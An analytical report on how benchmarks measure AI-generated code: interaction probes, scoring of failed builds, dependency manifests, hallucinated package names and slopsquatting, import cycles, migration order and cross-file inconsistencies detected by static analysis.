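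The probe can also miss responses that a visitor would see. Many scientific simulations draw on a canvas, an area of the page that a program fills with pixels. Mozilla's *&lt;canvas&gt;* page describes a canvas as "just a bitmap" with no information about the objects drawn on it. Moving a slider could therefore redraw an entire simulation of flowing water without changing any element in the DOM. The earlier *PaperVoyager* evaluation could have caught this because it compared screenshots and treated parts of a canvas as controls, but it needed a vision model to decide whether each difference was meaningful.

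The probe may also miss changes to text. I-WebGenBench says that its observer tracks lists of child elements, the subtrees below them, and attributes. The sample code on Mozilla's *MutationObserver* page tracks the same three. Detecting changes to text that is already on the page requires a further setting, which is off by default, according to that page's description of the observe() method. React's source code, as reproduced by Supermodel Tools, edits existing text in place where it can because this is faster than replacing it. If the probe used only the three listed settings, it could miss a button whose only effect was to raise a counter from 4 to 5.

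Sliders raise a smaller problem. A slider starts at its midpoint unless the programmer chooses another value, according to the reference page *&lt;input type="range"&gt;*. A test that sets such a slider to its midpoint does not move it, so even a page that works perfectly might not react. The *PaperVoyager* evaluation mostly avoided this by moving sliders to random positions.

Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, applies a similar rule to live websites. It reports a "dead click" when a visitor clicks a button, link or input and the page neither changes its DOM nor scrolls within seven seconds. Sentry warns on its *Replay Issues* page that Print and Download buttons can set off false alarms, and it lets developers exclude them. A Download button on a page of scientific charts would also set off a false alarm in I-WebGenBench.

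Some of these errors raise the interaction rate and others lower it, so their total effect on GPT-5.4's 48% to 66% is unclear. They may also affect some models more than others. A model that tends to draw its simulations on a canvas would score lower than an equally capable one that builds its charts from page elements. This bias alone could explain a gap of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain one as wide as that between GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5, especially as the vision model's scores also support that gap.

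Testing specified behaviour avoids most of these problems. *InteractScience* (2025), another benchmark of scientific demonstrations, combines programmed tests of the interaction logic with comparisons against reference images. Someone has to prepare those tests and images for every task, and I-WebGenBench's probe was meant to avoid that work.

### Programs that never built

In HCI, MiMo-V2.5 has an interaction rate of 54.3% and GPT-5.4 has 55.0%. With one run per model, this is a tie. But GPT-5.4 built all of its HCI pages, while MiMo-V2.5 built only 67.6%.

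Assume that the interaction rate covers only programs that built, and that it is an average over those programs. Counting each failed build as zero then means multiplying the two rates:

| HCI | Builds | Interaction, built programs only | Interaction, failed builds as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 67.6% | 54.3% | 36.7% |

The tie becomes an 18-point lead. The last column suits someone who asks each model for a page and can't repair a failed build. A developer who can fix build errors might care more about the column before it.

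The calculation assumes that the published rates leave out failed builds, which is almost certainly true. If they counted failed builds as zero, dividing them by the build rate would give the score for working pages alone. For Qwen-3-Max in biology, that score would be 112%, which is impossible. For MiMo-V2.5, it would be 54.3 ÷ 67.6, or about 80%, far better than GPT-5.4's, which is hard to believe of a model that received 4.5 points out of 40 for interaction across all fields. If the published rates pool all the controls, multiplying them by the build rate gives only an approximation, because pages with many controls count for more.

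The overall scores out of 100 seem to have the same problem. The team describes them as averages over all 201 tasks, and its rules give zero to a page that never compiles. But a breakdown of the scores by colour scheme covers only 173 pages by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those pages average 53.7, almost the same as the published overall score of 53.8. For Kimi-K2.5, the breakdown covers 200 pages and averages 49.1, against a published 48.9. The missing pages are probably the ones that failed to build. If they counted as zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro would drop to about 46, below Kimi-K2.5 at just under 49.

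It is also unclear whether the build success rate includes repaired builds. The main text of the I-WebGenBench paper describes generation in a single pass, but the appendix allows up to five rounds of repair. In each round, the model receives its source code and the end of the error log, and returns a corrected file. Including repaired builds could make a large difference, as it did for GLM-5.2 in *OpenHarmony Bench*. The repair messages contain compiler errors but no information about unresponsive controls, so repair mainly raises the build rate. A model could even get a page to compile by deleting the chart that caused the error. If the reported builds include repaired ones, part of the gap between build success and interaction may therefore come from the repair procedure.

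Other evaluators have been more open about how they handle failed programs. In *VISTA*, an application that does not launch scores zero for both placement and behaviour on every affected control, and is included in the average. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) reports the number of validly evaluated pages next to each result. For example, GPT-5's success rate with a plain prompt is 31.1% with an N of 103, which covers all the pages in the benchmark.

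## The view that dependency correctness needs its own measure

A program can build, run and pass every test even if its manifest is wrong. The booking page with the undeclared date package failed to build, but suppose its manifest had also listed a calendar widget that needs the same package. The installer would have downloaded the date package for the widget, and the booking page would have worked. The page would break only when a new version of the widget stopped using the date package, even if nobody had changed the page's code.

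In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) argue that evaluators should measure dependencies separately from behaviour. They also point out that people use manifests for more than installation. Security teams scan them for packages with known vulnerabilities, and companies use them to check licences. A listed package that the program never uses can raise a false alarm, and a package missing from the list may escape inspection.

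### Declared, installed and loaded packages

Vangala and Malik ask a coding agent for a complete program with its manifest, and try to run it in a clean environment. If it fails, the agent receives the error message and has up to ten rounds of repair. They then compare three sets of packages:

- The *declared* set contains the packages in the agent's first manifest.
- The *installed* set contains everything the installer downloads for the final version of the program, including transitive dependencies.
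- The *traced* set contains the packages that the final version loads during one run. A tool named Sciunit logs every file the program opens, and the file's location shows which package it belongs to.

The measures compare the sizes of these sets and their overlaps:

Phantom rate = (declared but never loaded) ÷ declared

Hidden rate = (loaded but not declared) ÷ loaded

Bloat rate = (installed but never loaded) ÷ installed

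Inflation ratio = installed ÷ declared

Precision = (declared and loaded) ÷ declared

Recall = (declared and loaded) ÷ loaded

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a single program, precision is normally 1 minus the phantom rate, and recall is 1 minus the hidden rate. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Vangala and Malik give the example of a manifest that lists only pandas, a Python package for working with tables. Python's installer also downloads numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six, which pandas relies on, so declaring one package installs six. For the other measures, we assume that a run of the program loads every installed package except tzdata, a collection of time-zone data. The table compares this manifest with two others for the same program. One adds tabulate, a table-printing package that the program never uses, and the other lists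 all six installed packages.

| | pandas only | pandas and tabulate | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Installed | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Loaded | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Phantom rate | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| Hidden rate | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Bloat rate | 17% | 29% | 17% |
| Inflation ratio | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

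Most programmers would write the first manifest. It installs everything the program needs, but its F1 is only 0.33 because it leaves out four of the five loaded packages. The inflation ratio can also mislead, since adding the useless package lowers the ratio from 6.0 to 3.5.

### Results for three coding agents

The study covers 50 tasks, such as analysing a data file, encrypting a document or reading a QR code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each did every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for 600 runs. Claude Code then did all its tasks twice more, bringing the total to 1,000. Each program ran in its own clean container. After repair, nearly all the programs ran, so a score based only on final success would have shown almost no difference between the agents.

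The manifests were much less accurate:

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.944 | 0.713 | 0.765 | 2.06 |
| Java | 0.940 | 0.653 | 0.708 | 3.97 |
| JavaScript | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.219 | 11.40 |
| C++ | 0.049 | 0.729 | 0.018 | about 1 |

(Vangala and Malik calculate F1 for each program and then take the average, so it doesn't follow from the precision and recall in the same row.)

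In Python and Java, the agents rarely declared packages that the program didn't load (phantoms), and most of their errors were omissions. In JavaScript they made both kinds of error, but the average combines very different F1 scores: 0.493 for Claude Code, 0.143 for Codex and 0.005 for Gemini. Yargs, which reads command-line options, appears 46 times among the JavaScript phantoms, while the next most common package appears 8 times. A program that uses yargs would normally load it when it starts, so either the code never used it or the trace missed it.

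The published JavaScript phantom rate is about 49%, but a precision of 0.413 implies 59%. The figures differ because Vangala and Malik count a program that neither declares nor loads any package as zero in the phantom rate, but leave it out of the precision. The gap implies that about one in six of the JavaScript programs used no external packages. The hidden rate and the rate implied by recall differ by the same proportion.

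The very low C++ scores are weak evidence about the agents, because the trace cannot detect many C++ libraries. These libraries are *header-only*, which means the compiler builds their source text into the finished program and there is no separate file to load. The most common one, nlohmann_json, appears 65 times among the phantoms, although the programs may well have used it. Vangala and Malik acknowledge this problem.

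Names probably caused further errors. OpenSSL, an encryption library, appears 16 times among the C++ phantoms, and "crypto" appears 16 times among the hidden packages. Libcrypto is part of OpenSSL, so the study seems to have counted the same library as two mistakes.

The failed C++ builds provide better evidence than the trace. In 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts, the program relied on a system library, such as OpenSSL, that the clean container did not have.

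### Packages that a programmer would not list

A project's manifest usually lists only the packages that its own code uses, and the installer works out the rest. The installer can also record the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, in a separate *lockfile*. In a JavaScript project, for example, the manifest is package.json and the lockfile is package-lock.json.

Much of the low recall reflects this practice. The packages most often hidden in Python were python-dateutil, pytz and six, all of which come with pandas in the example above. In Java they were two components of Jackson, a popular library for reading and writing data. Other parts of Jackson bring them in automatically. Omitting these packages doesn't stop the program from installing.

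Vangala and Malik asked the agents to list transitive dependencies and give exact versions, so agents that left these out failed to follow instructions. The full list is also useful. If a manifest gives only pandas, someone who installs the program next year may get a newer version of numpy, and the program may behave differently. A security scan that reads only the manifest will also miss numpy, although one that reads the lockfile or the installed environment will find it. But the recall of 0.713 in Python does not mean that the other 29% of packages were missing when the program ran.

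A fairer test of an ordinary manifest would check whether it includes every package the code imports directly. An earlier study from the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, comes close to this. Of its 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without correction. Java had the lowest rate, at 44.0%. When a project failed, the researchers installed missing packages and fixed bugs until it ran or they gave up.

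The paper found few missing packages. It reports that 13% of the projects had incomplete manifests, but its counts by agent and language add up to 13 projects, or 4.3%. Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, while bugs in the code caused 50. An evaluator who only wants to predict whether a program will run therefore gains little from measuring missing packages separately.

The paper's best-known figure is a 13.5-fold expansion from declared packages to those needed at runtime. In one machine-learning project, the agent declared three packages and the program loaded 52. However, the paper gives two incompatible sets of results for the average:

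| | Python | JavaScript | Java | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, text | 12.3 | 9.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Earlier study, chart | 2.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Vangala and Malik | 2.06 | 11.40 | 3.97 | 5.8 |

The newer study supports the chart for Python and the text for JavaScript, and its Java ratio is lower than either. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and methods. In particular, the earlier study counted installed packages in Java and JavaScript but loaded packages in Python. The 13.5 figure is too uncertain to quote as a general result.

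### Limits of tracing a single run

A trace shows only what the program loads during one run. One of the 50 tasks is a converter between several data formats. If the test run converts only a spreadsheet, the program may never load the package it needs for another format, and that package will count as a phantom. Vangala and Malik assume such cases are rare. That seems reasonable for small programs with one main function, but less so for an application with many features. Running the program several times with different inputs and combining the traces would reduce the error.

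Repair causes a different problem, because the declared set comes from the first manifest and the traced set comes from the final code. Suppose an agent first uses one package for reading PDFs, gets an error, and switches to another. The first package then counts as a phantom and the second as hidden, even if each manifest matched the code that came with it. This could affect many of the Java and C++ results, since programs in those languages often needed repair. Vangala and Malik could check this by calculating the rates separately for programs that ran on the first attempt.

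A trace also doesn't show whether a package was a sensible choice. The researchers marked in advance the tasks that a programmer could solve with the *standard library*, the code that comes with the language. Claude Code added at least one external package in 91.8% of these tasks, averaged over the four languages, and in all of the C++ ones. Codex added external packages much less often in Python and JavaScript. Claude Code's precision in Python was still 0.990, because its programs did load the packages they declared. For example, pandas is not a phantom dependency in a program that imports it to add up one column, even though the program doesn't need it.

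Extra packages give security teams more code to check and more updates to follow. A well-tested package can still be better than code the agent writes from scratch, even when the standard library would be enough. The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to add packages, since it asked for a file listing all dependencies with exact versions.

### Three runs of the same agent

Claude Code never declared the same set of packages in all three runs of a task, in any of the four languages. In Python, it declared an average of 5.5 different packages per task across the three runs, but an average of only 0.2 appeared in all three.

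Vangala and Malik measure agreement by dividing the number of packages that two manifests share by the number that appear in either. Claude Code's runs averaged 0.113 in Python and 0.068 in JavaScript. Manifests from different agents had no package in common in 36.0% of comparisons in Python and 63.3% in JavaScript.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. If one manifest lists only pandas and another lists all six packages from the example, their agreement is 1/6, or 0.17, even though they install the same packages. Comparing the sets of installed packages would remove this effect. But the effect cannot explain the pairs that had nothing in common, because both manifests in the example include pandas.

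Two different manifests can also both be correct, since there are often several good packages for the same job. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that either manifest is wrong. Low agreement matters more to an organisation that reviews the packages in its software. If a team approves one version of a program and then asks the agent to write it again, the new version will probably need another review.

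### Filling in a missing manifest

Vangala and Malik compare each manifest with code that the same agent wrote, so an agent that writes simpler programs has an easier task. In *DI-BENCH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same code. They collected 581 real projects in Python, JavaScript, Rust and C#, deleted the lists of dependencies, asked the models to restore them, and then ran each project's own tests.

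The *executability rate* is the share of projects that pass all their tests with the restored list. The *fake rate* is the share of listed dependencies that don't exist. Precision and recall compare the model's list with the developers' original, so a model isn't penalised for omitting transitive packages that the developers also left out.

GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, had these results on the 387 smaller projects:

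| Language | Precision | Recall | Fake rate | Executability | Executability with corrected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 61.8% | 73.6% | 2.8% | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| JavaScript | 86.9% | 67.7% | 4.8% | 43.2% | 67.4% |
| C# | 59.9% | 39.4% | 3.7% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Rust | 93.7% | 74.4% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 38.8% |

The last column shows executability after the researchers replaced the model's version numbers and other package settings with the correct ones. In Rust, it more than tripled. The model had named most of the right packages, but a Rust project in this group has about 11 dependencies, and one wrong setting can stop it from building. A measure that compares only package names, such as Vangala and Malik's F1, would miss these errors.

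Removing the fake packages had much less effect, raising executability by at most about two points. Fake packages therefore explained only a small part of GPT-4o's failures.

The *DI-BENCH* results are little guide to what current agents can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models had to answer from the source text alone, without installing anything or reading an error message. Newer benchmarks mostly give agents a machine to work on. In *DeployBench* (2026), an agent receives a research paper, its code and an almost empty Linux machine, and has to set up everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden test checks whether it succeeded. *FDE-Bench* (2026) also tests agents on configuring environments for deployment.

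Such benchmarks are more realistic, but they assess the finished environment. An agent can succeed by installing a missing package by hand without adding it to the manifest, so the next user gets the same error. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a test of the agent's dependency choices. The test would include pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has a suitable package, to see whether the agent reuses it or adds another. It would also compare agents with simple rules, such as preferring the standard library, which would help identify unnecessary packages that tracing cannot detect.

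### Invented packages and the attack that uses them

The fake rate also matters for security, which *DI-BENCH* did not examine. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI or npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. If a model often recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can upload a malicious package under that name. A user who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term *slopsquatting* for this attack.

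A build success rate is a poor measure of this risk. If nobody has registered an invented package name, installation fails and the build score reflects the error. Once an attacker registers the name, installation succeeds, so the score may not show the error. Malicious code can run during installation, so it may do harm before anyone tests the program's behaviour.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

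The attack would be impractical if every invented name appeared only once. The researchers therefore reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. According to IT Brew (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared again every time.

Tests with real users suggest that some people and agents follow such advice. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under the invented name huggingface-cli and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, a name that a model had apparently formed by combining two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Nobody had planted the name, but it had already spread, and agents were trying to run the package. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic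 Botnets*, found that models also invent addresses of code repositories and names of add-ons for agents, which attackers could register in the same way.

### The latest rates

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the prompts of Spracklen and colleagues to five newer models in April 2026. The November version of the paper checks the names against the live registries:

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of responses with an invented name |
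|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

Commercial models had improved little on the 5.2% average of 2024. The large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested. Smaller open models may still do worse. The study excludes agents that can look up a package before recommending it, so it probably overstates the risk for people who use such agents.

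GPT-5.4-mini is the worst model in the first column and the best in the second. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Those responses contain no packages, so they don't affect the share of mentions that are invented, but they lower the share of responses with an invented name. The first column better indicates how far a user can trust a package name the model gives.

Rates of a few percent are also sensitive to how evaluators recognise an invented name. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction concerned Python packages that are imported under a different name. For example, a program that uses the PyYAML package contains the line "import yaml". The earlier versions counted some names from correct lines like this as inventions.

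*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake. Standard-library modules such as json are not in the public registries, so an evaluator who checks only the registries will count them as invented. In tests of eight small open models, this mistake raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found none, so it does not affect every study.

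Checking the registry can also make a model look too good. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a tool to extract tables from PDFs. A model may tell the user to install tabula, a real package that formats text tables and has had no new release since 2012. The user needed tabula-py, but a fake rate would count tabula as correct. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, half of the wrong names already belonged to lookalikes or low-quality packages on PyPI.

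Attackers can lower the measured rate of invented packages by registering the invented names, because those packages then exist. Evaluators can avoid this by checking when each package was first registered. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends. Churilov instead sets the cutoff at the time the model produced the name.

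Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had become real packages about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. That is only about 1%, and some of the registrations may have come from researchers trying to protect users. But all five models had invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with a single malicious package. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had hosted malware and that the registries had since removed.

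## The view that structure and order can be checked without running the program

A manifest covers only code from outside the program. The program's own files also depend on one another, and each must be able to find what it uses when it uses it. Some researchers argue that evaluators can check much of this through *static analysis*, which means reading the code without running it. A static check works even on a program that doesn't build, covers code that no test runs, and can identify the file and line at fault. It is also fast. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, report that their checks take a median of 47 milliseconds per file, whereas Vals AI spends about 2 dollars testing one application through the browser.

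### Putting four files in order

Suppose the booking page consists of four files. One holds settings such as the database's address, one calculates dates, one saves and lists bookings, and one displays the page. Each arrow points from a file to another file that it needs:

```
page.tsx ────► bookings.ts ────► settings.ts
   │                │
   └────────────────┴──────────► dates.ts
```

A *dependency order* puts every file after the files it depends on. *Topological sorting* finds one by repeatedly picking a file with no unpicked dependencies. The numbers below show how many unpicked dependencies each file has.

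| Step | settings.ts | dates.ts | bookings.ts | page.tsx | Next in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | settings.ts |
| 2 | placed | 0 | 1 | 2 | dates.ts |
| 3 | placed | placed | 0 | 1 | bookings.ts |
| 4 | placed | placed | placed | 0 | page.tsx |

At step 1, dates.ts could also have gone first, so this graph has two valid orders. An evaluator who accepts only one will reject some correct answers.

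Now suppose dates.ts also has to mark fully booked days, so it needs bookings.ts. The sort places settings.ts and then stops, because dates.ts and bookings.ts must each come after the other, and page.tsx must come after both. Files that need each other in a loop form a *cycle*, and a graph with a cycle has no valid order.

### A cycle that bundles and then crashes

A cycle doesn't always cause a failure, because a program has more than one kind of order. The *build order* is the order in which tools process a program's parts. JavaScript allows import cycles, but Go, a compiled language, doesn't, so a Go program with a cycle never builds.

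Mozilla's *ES modules* (2018) describes three phases in which a browser handles JavaScript files, or *modules*. The browser first loads the files from the top down, in the *load order*, because it has to read the page's main file to learn which others to fetch. It then reserves a place in memory for each value that the modules share and connects the imports to those places. Finally, it runs the modules from the bottom up, in the *initialisation order*, to fill in the values. In the booking page, page.tsx comes first in the load order and last in the initialisation order.

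MDN's *ReferenceError* page, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, gives an example of two modules that import each other. The main module, a.js, imports b and sets a to 2. The other module, b.js, imports a, prints it immediately, and sets b to 1.

1. The browser loads a.js and then b.js. The import in b.js leads back to a.js, which the browser already has, so loading succeeds.
2. It reserves places for a and b. Every import matches an export, so this succeeds too.
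3. It runs b.js first, because a.js needs it. The code tries to print a, which has no value until a.js runs, and the program stops with an error.

Bundling doesn't remove the problem. In *Breaking down circular dependencies in JavaScript*, Braun (2025) combined a similar pair of modules into one file using the popular bundler Webpack, and the bundled file failed with the same error. An evaluation would record a successful build followed by a crash on launch.

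In MDN's corrected version, `b.js` waits ten milliseconds before printing `a`. Both modules have run by then, so the program prints 2. The cycle is still there, so a tool that looks only for cycles would flag both versions. Braun once worked on a project full of circular imports that caused no trouble, because the code used the imported values only inside functions that ran later.

In Python, whether a circular import works can depend on how someone starts the program. Third Bit's *Circular Imports* (2020) shows two files that work when another program imports them but crash when a user runs the first one directly, although the import graph is the same in both cases. Python gives a directly run file a different internal name, so the second file's import loads another copy of the first file. That copy calls a function that the second file has not yet defined.

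Chen and Li (2026), in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary*, tested how well warnings about circular imports match real bugs. They confirmed 1,429 import bugs in the histories of ordinary Python projects, including 945 circular imports, and reduced some of the bugs to pairs of small programs, one from before the fix and one from after. Pylint, a standard checking tool, flagged all 30 of the faulty programs with cycles, but its warning disappeared in only 9 of the corrected ones. Chen and Li chose the pairs for variety, so the warning may disappear more often after typical fixes. In the original projects, Pylint found only 14 of the 30 cycles, so it misses faults as well as raising false alarms.

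Language models make such mistakes too, and a single mistake can disable a whole project. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the task of upgrading Falcon, a Python framework for web services. One file imported part of Falcon by its full name while Falcon was still initialising. No test could start, so the model failed all five parts of the task, although a different form of the same import would have worked.

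An error message doesn't always lead to a repair. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes an agent that had created a file and a folder with the same import name, so that a module tried to import a class from itself. The agent recognised the circular import but proposed replacing the faulty line with an identical one. A static check for duplicate module names could have found the actual cause.

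### Database migrations

Order also matters outside the source files. A *migration* is a script that changes the structure of a database. Suppose the booking site has one migration that creates a table of bookings and another that adds a column to it for the number of nights. If the second runs first, it fails because the table doesn't exist yet, but the site's code still builds because the build never touches the database.

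Some frameworks let developers list, in each migration, the migrations that must run before it. A tool can then sort the migrations in the same way as the four files, and report a missing migration or a cycle without opening the database.

This check is only as reliable as the declared dependencies. For example, one migration might copy every guest's name into a new table, and another might delete the old column of names. If the second doesn't declare that it depends on the first, both orders satisfy the dependency graph, including the one that deletes the names before they are copied.

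### Asking models to find the order

*DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out the dependencies in existing programs. The benchmark has three tasks and uses 2,683 real projects in eight languages.

In *dependency recognition*, the model reads several files and must list each one after the files it calls. The score is the share of lists that match the reference order exactly.

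In *repository construction*, the model sees a description of the project and of each file, but no code, and predicts which files call which. The score compares the predicted graph with the real one:

Score = 0.15 × F1 for files + 0.85 × F1 for arrows

Suppose a model includes all four files for the booking page and predicts three arrows, two of them correct. Its precision for arrows is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, which gives an F1 of 0.57. The overall score is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.57, or about 0.64.

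In *multi-file editing*, the model adds a feature to a chain of two to four files, sometimes by creating a new file. A judging model compares the edited code with a human-corrected reference. Correctness and fit with the purpose each count for 25% of the score, accuracy and completeness of the functions for 20% each, and code quality for 10%. The score doesn't depend on running the edited program.

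Du and colleagues tested more than 25 models. These are the averages over the eight languages for four of the better ones:

| Model | Dependency recognition | Repository construction | Multi-file editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 40.8 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 |

All of these models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the relationship between the columns is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest recognition score in this table and the highest editing score, which does not fit Du and colleagues' conclusion that models strong in dependency recognition excel at multi-file editing. Its recognition score for Java was only 9.4%. This may reflect how it presented its answers more than what it understood, since a list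 that is correct except for being in reverse order scores zero.

Exact matching is also fair only if there is only one valid order. That is true of a simple chain, where each file calls just one other, but not of the booking page.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, used a better rule that accepts any valid order. They gave eight models descriptions of 100 classes, which are units of code that group data with the functions that work on it, called methods. The models had to put the methods in order so that each came after the ones it calls. Gemini 3 Flash gave an invalid order for 3 classes and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 11, with the other six models in between.

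Those figures make the task look easier than it is, because in 45 of the classes no method depends on another and every order is valid. Among the other 55, the error rates were about 5% to 20%. The models tended to follow the order that the methods' names suggested. For example, they scheduled extracting before formatting when extracting depended on formatting.

Tracing calls through a whole project seems to be harder. *RepoReasoner* (2026) reports that even top models missed many of the files a program calls, although most of the files they named were correct. For ordering, a missing arrow is usually worse than an extra one because it can allow an invalid order, while an extra arrow rules out some valid orders or, at worst, creates a false cycle.

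### Changes that are valid alone

A model that understands an existing project may still write code that doesn't fit into it. Mothukuri and Parizi call this the *patchwork problem*, where each change is valid by itself but the project is inconsistent. For example, new code in the booking site might read the price from a setting called ROOM_PRICE when the settings file defines it as NIGHTLY_RATE. A reader would have to open both files to see the error.

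Changes by different agents can conflict in the same way. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents worked on the image library Pillow without exchanging messages. After the merge, one file imported a second, which tried to use part of the first before that part had loaded, and the library crashed.

Mothukuri and Parizi divide such failures into eight categories, illustrated here with the booking site:

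| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbol resolution | A file imports a function that no file defines |
| Phantom internal API | The page calls the site's own save function with the wrong arguments |
| Dependency hallucination | The code imports an external package that the manifest doesn't list |
| Build or configuration incoherence | The code reads a setting that the project never declares |
| Resource coherence | The code opens a missing email template, or a function can end without returning the value it promises |
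| Control-flow coherence | Some lines follow a return statement, so they can never run |
| Cross-file contracts | The server sends "user_name" but the page reads "username" |
| Security structure | Deleting a booking requires no log-in, although all similar actions do |

The framework builds eight graphs of a project, including its imports, function calls and settings, and looks for contradictions. It uses established tools where they work well, and new detectors for faults that span several kinds of file.

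### How the missing-configuration detector works

Programs often read settings from *environment variables*, named values that the computer supplies when a program starts. The detector checks for variables that the code requires but the project doesn't declare.

1. It collects every line that reads a variable without a default value. In Python this means the form os.environ["NAME"], which raises an error if the variable is missing.
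2. It discards lines that the program protects, for example by first checking that the variable exists or by handling the error.
3. It lists the variables declared in the project's settings files, including the example file that shows users what to fill in. It then reports each remaining line whose variable is not on the list.

| Line in the booking site | Result |
|---|---|
| os.environ.get("CURRENCY", "EUR") | not collected in step 1, because it has a default |
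| os.environ["MAIL_KEY"], with code to handle a missing key | discarded in step 2 |
| os.environ["DATABASE_URL"], declared in the example file | cleared in step 3 |
| os.environ["ROOM_PRICE"], declared nowhere | reported |

Mothukuri and Parizi say that each reported line will crash the program if the variable is absent. This is true of the Python form, but in JavaScript a missing variable has the value "undefined", and the program may continue with a wrong result or no result.

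The variable may also be set after all, because developers can supply settings at deployment. In one of the paper's examples, a web application published on GitHub, the detector reported seven uses of four undeclared variables. One of the four is a secret key, which developers have good reason to keep out of a public project and enter on the hosting service instead. The deployed application may therefore work. The warning is still useful to anyone who downloads the code, since no file lists the settings they need to provide.

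The detector can also miss real faults, because it checks only that a setting exists, not that it is available during the build. Vals AI found applications that had been built without their database's address. The address appears in a settings file, so the detector would not flag them.

### Results for 336 generations and 43 repositories

Mothukuri and Parizi took 60 tasks from ten well-maintained open-source projects in Python and TypeScript. GPT-4o produced 192 changes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 144, or 336 in total. Separately, the researchers checked 43 published projects that people had built with AI tools.

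| Category | 336 generations | 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | 18 | 5 |
| Build or configuration incoherence | 12 | 148 |
| Dependency hallucination | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal API | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | 2 | 62 |
| Control-flow coherence | 0 | 16 |
| Security structure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 1,152 |

The 67 failures were in 42 of the 336 generations (12.5%). Type checkers caught two of the failures. The tests, security scanners and simple searches for suspicious text caught none, so the usual checks missed 65 of the 67 (97%).

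This is good evidence that the new detectors find failures that the usual tools miss. It doesn't show that those tools miss 97% of all structural failures, because the total of 67 includes only failures the framework found and would leave out any that a test caught but the framework missed.

The quality of the evidence also varies by category. The researchers manually confirmed all 20 findings in the four categories covering configuration, packages, internal calls and symbols. For the 47 findings in the other categories, they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove patterns of false alarms. They acknowledge that these other categories still need an independent audit.

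Giving the models more of the project to read did not reduce the number of failures. There were 8 failures in the 96 generations where the model saw only the task description, and 24 in the 72 where it also saw ten similar files. This comparison is rough because the two groups cover partly different tasks. When the models received the files that the real change had involved, there were 18 failures in 72 generations, but none concerned a missing setting.

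Both models date from 2024, but newer models still make at least some of these mistakes. According to *No More Import Errors* (2026), GPT-5.2 produced invalid imports in 18 of 103 tasks that involved writing tests for Java projects. The paper also cites an analysis in which all eight coding agents left import errors in some of their final submissions, even though they could run their code.

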